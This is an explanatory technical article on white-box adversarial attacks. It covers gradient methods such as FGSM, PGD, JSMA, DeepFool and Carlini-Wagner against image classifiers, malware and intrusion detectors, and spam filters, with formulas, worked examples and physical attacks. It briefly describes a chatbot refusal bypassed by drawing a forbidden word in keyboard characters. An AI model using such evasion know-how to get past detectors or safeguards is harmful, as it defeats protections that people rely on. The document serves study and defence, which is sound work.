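# Adversarial attacks on computer vision, IoT networks and natural language processing: how white-box techniques carry across domains

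## What a white-box attack is, and what images, network traffic and text give it to change

Machine learning models sort photographs, filter email and monitor networks for intruders. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make such a model give a wrong output. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate directly which alteration will cause an error, instead of guessing.

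The best-known calculations of this kind come from research on image classifiers. Researchers have since applied them to intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic and flag attacks. Some of that traffic comes from the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked everyday devices such as cameras, thermostats and sensors. Other researchers have applied the same calculations to models that read or write text. The underlying problem is the same each time, but what an attacker can alter differs a great deal, and so does the test of whether the altered input is still a picture of a cat or a working piece of malware.

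### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. For a picture of a handwritten digit, $x$ holds the brightness of every pixel and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how wrong that answer is when the correct class is $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss over a large set of labelled examples.

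The gradient gives the direction for each adjustment. It has one entry for each adjustable number, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the number rises. If the entry for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. To train a model, a developer takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The same software computes both gradients, so a white-box attack needs little beyond what the developer already has.

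In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make to $x$. For images, $\Delta(x)$ usually contains every change no larger than a budget ε, measured by some chosen distance. For text the plus sign is a loose way of writing, since nobody can add 0.3 to a word, and $x+\delta$ simply stands for the edited input. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field and its history, put the problem in a more general form, as a search over a space of permitted modifications, and fit spam, malware and images into it.

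### The four parts of an attack

An attack can be divided into an objective, a set of allowed changes, a search step, and a check that the result is still valid. An early gradient attack by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) has all four parts. They described it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online in 2017. They attacked models with two classes, where a function $g(x)$ is positive for inputs the model treats as malicious and negative for the rest. Lowering $g$ for a malicious input has the same effect as raising its loss.

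The objective is the quantity the attacker optimizes. An attacker can look for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and made the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer within that limit, because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They argue that minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should plot accuracy as the limit increases. This curve can reverse a ranking of models, because the model with better accuracy on clean data may be the one whose accuracy collapses at a smaller limit.

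A budget caps the total change an attacker can make, and hard limits restrict how each value can change. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, each image had 784 pixel values, which had to stay between black and white, and the changes could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels. That is enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white, or to shift every pixel by about six levels out of 255. In the other experiment, on PDF files that carry malware, the target model counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Deleting an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, whereas adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the counts increase but not decrease. The budget limited the number of added keywords.

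To search, they used a loop that computes the gradient at the current input, takes a small step that lowers $g$, and, if the result lies outside the budget, moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The loop repeats until further steps barely lower $g$. Image researchers later developed much the same loop independently, and it is now standard under the name projected gradient descent (PGD).

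The attacker then has to check that the altered input still belongs to its original class. Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the pixels, took it for a "7". With $g$ alone as the objective, the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. Adding a term that rewards similarity to known members of the other class produced something like a blend of both digits. A person might well hesitate over that blend, and if the image is no longer clearly a 3, the classifier may not have made a mistake. For the PDF files, the check relied on the format, which lets anyone append a new version with extra objects while the malicious content stays in place.

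The PDF results show why the division is useful. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. Small neural networks seemed much more robust, but largely because of a weakness in the search step. The gradient of $g$ was close to zero over large regions of their input, so the loop stopped after a few steps without finding a way past them. Many more files got through once the attack included the term that rewards similarity to harmless files, which gave the search a usable gradient again.

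### What the attacker knows and wants

In Biggio and Roli's account, full knowledge covers the training data, the features (the numbers by which the model represents an input), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access similarly in its taxonomy of attacks. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, typically the features and the type of model but not the parameters or training data. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

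Authors define these categories differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) classify attacks that use the model's confidence scores as grey-box, while NIST classifies them as black-box. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. For example, someone attacking a classifier of animal photographs already knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

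Rosenberg and colleagues object that white-box access is rarely realistic in security, because the makers of detection products do not publish their models. The usual reply is that white-box attacks are for worst-case testing, which defenders can do because they have full access to their own models. Biggio and Roli say that such tests put an empirical upper bound on the damage an attack can do. That is true only if the search comes close to the worst allowed change, and it did not for the flat neural networks above.

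A second reply is that an attacker who cannot see the model can build a substitute. Biggio and colleagues also simulated this in their PDF experiments. The attacker trained a surrogate model on just 100 files, using the target's outputs as labels, and attacked the surrogate. The altered files evaded the real target only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a tendency known as transferability.

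What the attacker wants determines the objective. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, which is the problem as stated above. A targeted attack picks a class $t$ in advance and minimises $L(f(x+\delta), t)$, so that the model becomes confident in that particular answer. Where there are only two classes, as in a detector that separates harmful traffic from harmless, the two kinds of attack coincide. (Some security papers use "targeted" differently, for an attack aimed at a particular user or service.)

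In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the model is in use so that the model classifies something harmful as harmless. Image researchers use the term more loosely, for any error an attacker induces at that stage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to make errors. An attacker might teach a road-sign classifier to read any stop sign with a certain mark on it as a speed limit sign. Gradients can help with poisoning too, but FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack), PGD and the methods derived from them change the input to a trained model.

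### Pixels, flow records and tokens

An image classifier receives an array of pixel values. A model for network traffic often receives a flow record, a table row that summarises one connection by features such as its duration, packet count and protocol. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. The table sets out what this means for an attacker.

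| | Image | Flow record | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | Fixed: 784 for a 28 × 28 grey digit, 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph | Fixed, usually some tens of columns | Varies with length; each position holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more |
| Do small steps exist? | Yes, nearly everywhere: 256 levels per value | In some columns: a duration can grow by a millisecond, but a protocol is one or another | No: the nearest alternative is a different token |
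| What "unchanged" means | The picture shows the same object | The traffic is valid and still does its harm | The text has the same meaning and reads acceptably |
| Who judges it | A person looking at it, though researchers usually substitute a distance | Whoever sends the traffic and observes whether it works | A reader, though researchers often substitute an automatic similarity score |

Images are the easy case because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, an attacker can change every pixel to another valid colour and still have a valid picture. The distance used to limit the change mostly affects how it looks. A limit on the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance) spreads a faint disturbance over the whole image. A limit on the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 distance, as in the digit experiment) tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels, which looks like salt-and-pepper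 noise. Neither distance measures what a person sees, but each is a tolerable substitute when the limit is small.

No comparable substitute exists for traffic. Even a small edit can produce a row that describes no possible connection, such as one in which the total number of bytes does not equal the packet count times the average packet size. A consistent row is still only a summary, so the attacker also needs real packets that would yield that row and still carry out the intrusion. This is the difference between working in feature space (the row) and working in problem space (the packets). Categories cause a separate difficulty, which Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate with a program's calls to the operating system. If the attacker wants a small change to a call that writes a file, neither a call that reads a file nor a call that writes to the system's settings is close to it in any sense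 that a gradient could use, and either one may break the program.

Text has this difficulty at every position. An attacker can compute gradients with respect to embeddings, which are lists of ordinary numbers, but only a finite set of embeddings corresponds to real tokens, and a small step from one of them almost never reaches another. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while replacing most of the text can leave the meaning intact. NIST describes an attack in which a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word in plain letters but complied when the attacker drew the word with keyboard characters.

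Images are the easiest domain to attack, but they also have the fewest attackers. Rosenberg and colleagues note that hardly anybody has a practical reason to make a photograph of a cat pass for a dog, while a ransomware writer earns nothing unless the ransomware gets past the detector. They think research has concentrated on images partly because image recognition is popular and partly because a complete attack is harder to carry out in security.

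### Evasion before deep learning

Research on attacking spam filters came before the 2014 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that barely visible changes to images could fool deep neural networks. Many accounts date the field from that finding, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a widespread misconception, as Biggio and Roli did nine years earlier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) worked out how a spammer with complete knowledge of a filter should edit a message. The filter added up a weight for each feature of the message and blocked it if the total was too high. Each possible edit carried a penalty for the spammer and lowered the total by a known amount, so the best attack was the set of edits with the smallest combined penalty that brought the total below the threshold. This was a white-box attack on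 text, and it needed no gradient loop because a weighted sum is simple enough to optimise directly.

A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured what a spammer could do without perfect knowledge against filters with just under 290,000 features. Adding 150 words or fewer, chosen with no feedback from the filter, got half of the blocked spam through. With test messages to learn from, the spammer needed 30 words. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. For network traffic, Biggio and colleagues cite "mimicry" attacks from 2006 that disguised malicious packets as normal traffic to get past intrusion detection.

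Most of this work concerned linear models. Non-linear models proved vulnerable too, although some researchers had hoped they would resist attack. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025% of the files past it, and they attributed this to the detector's non-linearity. But their attack was suited to linear models. The gradient method of Biggio and colleagues worked on non-linear ones, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to evade detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

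Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks independently and for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would change how the network classified it. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes they found were barely visible.

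## Gradient attacks built for image classifiers

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers published seven attacks on image classifiers that others later borrowed for work on network traffic and text. Some search for the smallest change that causes an error, and others for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. The attacks also differ in how they measure that size.

### Three ways to measure a change

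Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three distances in common use. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, they are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of nonzero } \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and attackers often minimise its square, which is the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest single change.

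In a 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. Lightening all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an ℓ0 distance of 784, an ℓ2 distance of 0.84 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03. The two changes are similar in size by ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows only the second, and an ℓ0 budget of ten pixels allows only the first.

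### The first search for a minimal change

In their search for the smallest change, Szegedy and colleagues measured the total squared change and aimed for a particular wrong class $t$. If $C(x)$ is the class the network predicts, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The condition on the class is awkward, because a predicted class jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

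$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(f(x+\delta),\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second makes the network confident in class $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If $c$ is too large, the image barely changes and the network still classifies it correctly. If $c$ is too small, the network is fooled, but by a larger change than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works. For each value, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

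According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they found that random sampling around an image was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, which are sparse in such a high-dimensional space, so they needed an optimiser. But the optimiser was slow, which limited the method's uses.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up on finding the smallest change. They fixed an ℓ∞ budget ε and looked for the change within it that raises the loss the most, treating the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the input. For a straight-line function the answer is simple. Each value should move as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction raises the loss:

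$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, or 0 if the entry is zero. The attack requires computing one gradient. For a targeted version, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A linear classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its score be $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and $b=-0.1$, and let it predict class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The input $x=(0.3,\,0.6,\,0.4)$ belongs to class A, and the classifier gets it right:

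$$s(x) = 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1.$$

For an input of class A, the loss rises as the score falls. The first and third inputs have positive weights, so the attacker lowers them, and the second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it. With ε = 0.05 the altered input is $(0.25,\,0.65,\,0.35)$, and its score is

$$s(x') = 0.5 - 0.65 + 0.175 - 0.1 = -0.075.$$

The label flips to B. The score falls by 0.175, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.05 \times 3.5$. No other change within this budget could lower it further, so FGSM gives the exact worst case for a linear model. A budget just over 0.1/3.5, or about 0.029, would have been enough to flip the label.

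For a neural network the straight line is only an approximation, but it is accurate enough for the attack to succeed often. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A linear model with one score per digit misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. They also show an example in which ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to fool a large photograph classifier.

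### Why tiny changes add up

When Goodfellow and colleagues wrote, the usual guess was that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They argued the opposite. If a linear score has $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$, the best attack within ε moves the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, $n$. For a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score changes by about 5.9. With 10 inputs and the same average weight and ε, it changes by about 0.0004.

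The same sum explains why random noise is much less harmful than changes of the same size in chosen directions. If the attacker moves each of the 150,528 values up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015.

The comparison between 150,528 inputs and 10 is somewhat unfair because weights do not usually stay the same size as the number of inputs, $n$, grows. Developers commonly start training with weights scaled in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep scores in a workable range. If trained weights followed that rule, the effect of an attack would grow with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, and the photograph would be about 120 times as exposed as the ten-input model instead of 15,000 times. If weights shrank as fast as $1/n$, the attacker would gain no advantage from the extra inputs. How much high dimension helps the attacker therefore depends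 on the weights that training produces.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. They also compared models on the same altered digits. When a neural network and a linear model both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a much less linear model, whose units respond only near a stored pattern. This model still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images made against it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

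Other evidence is mixed. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) claims to falsify the linear account. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. The study calculated the borders between regions and found that a step in the FGSM direction crossed more of them than a step in a random direction. This rules out the simplest version of the linear account, in which the image and its altered copy share one linear region, but the score could still rise steadily along a path that crosses many borders, which is all that Goodfellow's sum requires.

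The main rival explanation, as *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes it, attributes adversarial examples to features of the data that are predictive but not robust. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy would tend to use that texture, and an attacker could change it without changing anything a person looks at. On this account, the attacker exploits a real pattern that the network has learned from the pictures. Different networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same textures, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer.

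The two explanations can both be right, because the linear argument is about how small changes add up to a large effect, and the argument from features is about why a network responds to those changes.

### Many small steps

A single step follows the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their basic iterative method starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

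$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per step and took slightly more steps than needed to reach the limit ε. When ε was 16 levels, they took 20 steps.

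One study attacked Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a budget of four grey levels, FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy to 33.3%, and the iterative method reduced it to 12.7%. A targeted variant steered each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, and with a budget of eight levels it left the classifier with none of 102 images right. Each of these figures comes from a random sample of 102 images, so small differences between them mean little. Across 50,000 images, the effect of FGSM stayed about the same as the budget grew to 32 levels. Beyond that, the noise began to hide the picture from people too.

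PGD, in the form that became standard, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pick a random point within the budget and then repeat

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and the projection $\Pi$ returns a point to the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping each value. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shortens the whole change until its length is ε. (The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

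On the three-input classifier above, PGD does no better than FGSM. Starting from the original input with steps of 0.02, PGD lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.03 and then to −0.04. A full third step would exceed the budget, so projection shortens it and the score ends at −0.075, the same as with FGSM. Small steps help only when the score is nonlinear, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction and small steps lead to the same place as one large step.

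A nonlinear function may have many local peaks, and a search can get stuck on a poor one. To test how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their search could have missed an isolated higher peak. The conjecture also does not help with gradient masking, where a model still makes errors but its gradients are useless to the attacker.

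### Changing as few pixels as possible

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, minimised the number of pixels changed and let each one change completely. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of the network changes with each input. For a target class $t$ and an input $i$, the attacker reads two numbers from this table:

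$$u_i = \frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad v_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Raising pixel $i$ helps the attacker if it raises the score for $t$ and lowers the scores of the other classes taken together. The saliency map gives each pixel a value on that basis:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u_i < 0 \text{ or } v_i > 0,\\ u_i\,|v_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

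Few pixels pass both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues summed $u$ and $v$ over pairs of pixels. In their example, one pixel has $u=5$ and $v=0.1$ and narrowly fails the second condition. Another has $u=-0.5$ and $v=-6$ and fails the first. Together they have $u=4.5$ and $v=-5.9$, which pass both conditions by a wide margin. The attacker sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network predicts $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

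Changing at most 14.5% of the pixels, the attack made the classifier mistake a handwritten digit for a chosen other digit 97.1% of the time. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

Each attack took less than a second on these small images, but the method scales badly. A 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs to compare at every step, and a colour photograph with 150,528 values has about 11 billion. Computing the Jacobian also takes the equivalent of one gradient per class. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) remarks that the computation this requires, in both JSMA and DeepFool, has been largely overlooked. Papernot and colleagues had a reason to accept it, because they expected attacks that change few features to suit inputs such as malware, which an attacker cannot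 perturb as freely as an image.

### Walking to the nearest boundary

DeepFool looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces any wrong class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier that has two classes, where the answer is a matter of geometry. The boundary is the flat surface on which the score is zero, and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it:

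$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For the three-input classifier, this gives a change of about $(-0.038,\ +0.019,\ -0.010)$. Its ℓ2 length is 0.044, half that of the FGSM change at ε = 0.05. Most of the change falls on the first input, which has the largest weight. Even on a model this small, the best attack depends on which distance the attacker minimizes. An attacker who wanted to change as few inputs as possible would lower only the first, by slightly more than 0.05.

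With many classes, the attacker measures how far away each rival class is and heads for the nearest. Let $k_0$ be the class the network predicts for the original image. At the current point $x_i$, the attacker computes for every other class $k$

$$w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i), \qquad f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i).$$

If the network were linear, the boundary with class $k$ would lie at a distance of $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$. The attacker picks the class $l$ for which this is smallest and takes the step

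$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l.$$

Since the network is not really linear, the new point may fall short of the true boundary, so the attacker repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final change by 2% to make sure the point crosses the boundary. They found that fewer than three steps were usually enough, although the method does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

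"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" compares DeepFool with FGSM and Szegedy's method on a small network for handwritten digits. DeepFool changed images by an average of 20% of their ℓ2 length and took 110 milliseconds per attack. Szegedy's method averaged 25% and took more than 4 seconds, while FGSM averaged 100% and took 20 milliseconds. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because it is not designed for ℓ2 and had to use a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. But DeepFool's changes were also smaller by the ℓ∞ measure, at 0.10 compared with 0.26 for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, DeepFool needed an average change of about 0.2% of the image's ℓ2 length.

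DeepFool measures the distance to the decision boundary well because it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The inputs it produces are therefore barely misclassified, and Biggio and colleagues thought a defender could stop such inputs by moving a threshold.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's penalised search and asked which penalty works best. Their general form is

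$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot h(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $h$ is any function that is zero or negative exactly when the network predicts $t$. They tried seven such functions. The best needed changes about a third the size of the worst, and the worst was the ordinary training loss that earlier attacks had used.

They traced the problem to the way networks turn raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. When a network is very confident in the right answer, the probability of the target class is almost flat around the image. In their measurements the gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving was then far too large for the rest of the journey, and the search ran past small solutions. So they worked with the logits $Z$ directly:

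$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} Z(x')_j - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The penalty depends on the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the target class's score. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's score is higher by κ, which produces a more confident misclassification.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping can leave the search stuck on a flat spot at the edge of the range, so the ℓ2 version of the attack sets each pixel to $x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ and searches over the $w_i$ instead. Every value of $w_i$ gives a pixel between 0 and 1. The objective is then the squared ℓ2 distance plus $c \cdot h(x')$.

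The ℓ0 distance counts changed pixels and has no gradient, so the attacker runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixels that contributed least, fixes them at their original values, and repeats the attack on the remaining pixels. There is also a separate version for ℓ∞.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded against it on every image.

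In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, although about 1,000 would usually have given nearly the same answer. The table compares this with the other attacks. The range for PGD comes from *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), which reports it for Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

| Attack | Distance | What the attacker optimises | Gradients per image |
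|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | ℓ2 | Smallest change that yields class $t$ | Many, repeated for each value of $c$ |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | Highest loss within ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞ | Highest loss within ε | 20 for a budget of 16 grey levels |
| PGD | ℓ∞ (easily adapted to ℓ2) | Highest loss within ε | 7 to 100 for each random start |
| JSMA | ℓ0 | Fewest pixels changed to yield class $t$ | One per class for each pair of pixels: about 160 for an average digit |
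| DeepFool | ℓ2 | Smallest change that yields any wrong class | One per class for each step, usually for fewer than three steps |
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2, with versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | Smallest change that yields class $t$ | 200,000 in the fullest search |

Attacks that need little computation are suited to generating millions of adversarial examples, as developers do when they train a model on them, while more computationally intensive attacks are suited to testing a single model carefully.

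### When a small distance means "looks the same"

When the changes to an image are very small, a distance measure can reasonably stand in for a person's judgement. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness and discards any finer difference. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the sensor or the file to record. A tight ℓ∞ limit keeps the change to every pixel close to that threshold, so the object in the picture stays the same.

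The acceptable size of a perturbation depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues defend ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits because each pixel essentially represents ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily. On a photograph, the same ε would let each pixel change by a quarter of the full brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues limited changes to 16 out of 255 levels in most of their tests, since people see changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

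Sometimes a change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a "1" that DeepFool had altered so that the network read it as a "7", and magnified the change. They argue that changes two or three times the minimum needed to fool the network can turn the image into a different digit. Papernot and colleagues tested human participants, who correctly read 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which JSMA had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more.

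At least as often, a limit on pixel distance excludes harmless changes. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks identical, but every value along a sharp edge changes, and the ℓ∞ distance can be close to its maximum. The limit also excludes small rotations and changes of lighting, so a model that withstands every change within ε may still fail when somebody tilts the camera. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ limit as a natural starting point and called for better measures of similarity. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which of the three distances is best.

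### Attacks through a camera

An attacker who cannot edit the image file has to change the scene instead, and the change must still work after a camera captures it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with an office printer and a phone. They printed clean and altered photographs, photographed the pages by hand in normal indoor light, cropped the pictures automatically and passed them to the classifier. They still needed white-box access to make the altered images, but they did not adjust them for printing.

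With FGSM limited to changes of 16 grey levels per pixel, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed adversarial prints right, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Accuracy on the original adversarial files was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened the attack. The targeted iterative attack was stronger on the files, where it cut accuracy to 1.0%, but weaker on the photographed prints, where accuracy recovered to 60.0%. Its changes depended on exact combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera blurred away. In separate tests on digital images, changes of brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

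All these photographs were taken from roughly straight ahead. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) deals with other viewpoints by changing the objective. At each step, the attacker applies many random transformations to the altered image, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of lighting, and follows the gradient of the average result:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log f_t(T(x'))\big],$$

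where $T$ is a random transformation and $f_t$ is the probability of the target class. A change that works from only one angle contributes little to the average, so the search favours changes that work from many. The study used this method to make both flat images and solid objects that fooled a classifier from a range of viewpoints.

A printed patch goes further and drops the requirement that the change go unnoticed. The attacker optimises a small picture over many scenes and positions, then prints it and places it in view. The budget limits where the change goes but not its strength, so the patch can use any colours the printer can reproduce. Sharif and colleagues used a similar approach in 2016, making large changes to only the pixels on eyeglass frames. People wearing the frames fooled a face recognition system in photographs taken from the front. Patches and brightly coloured glasses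 are easy to see, but the attack works as long as nobody sees a reason to object, which pixel distance doesn't measure.

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested the original attack formulas on a small robot car they built. The car streams its camera images to a server, where a detector called YOLOv8 finds signs, traffic lights and other vehicles, and a controller sends steering commands back. They trained the detector on 70% of 2,414 frames from the car's own camera and tested it on the rest. A detector's loss combines errors in each box's position and label, but an attacker can take its gradient the same way as a classifier's. They used FGSM and a ten-step PGD with a step size of 0.01.

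On clean frames, the detector had a precision of 0.73 (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.68 (the share of real objects it found). At ε = 0.04, FGSM lowered precision to 0.38 and recall to 0.46, while PGD lowered them to about 0.22 and 0.15. Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate this ε with 8 grey levels out of 255, but it is about 10, so their attack was slightly stronger than they state.

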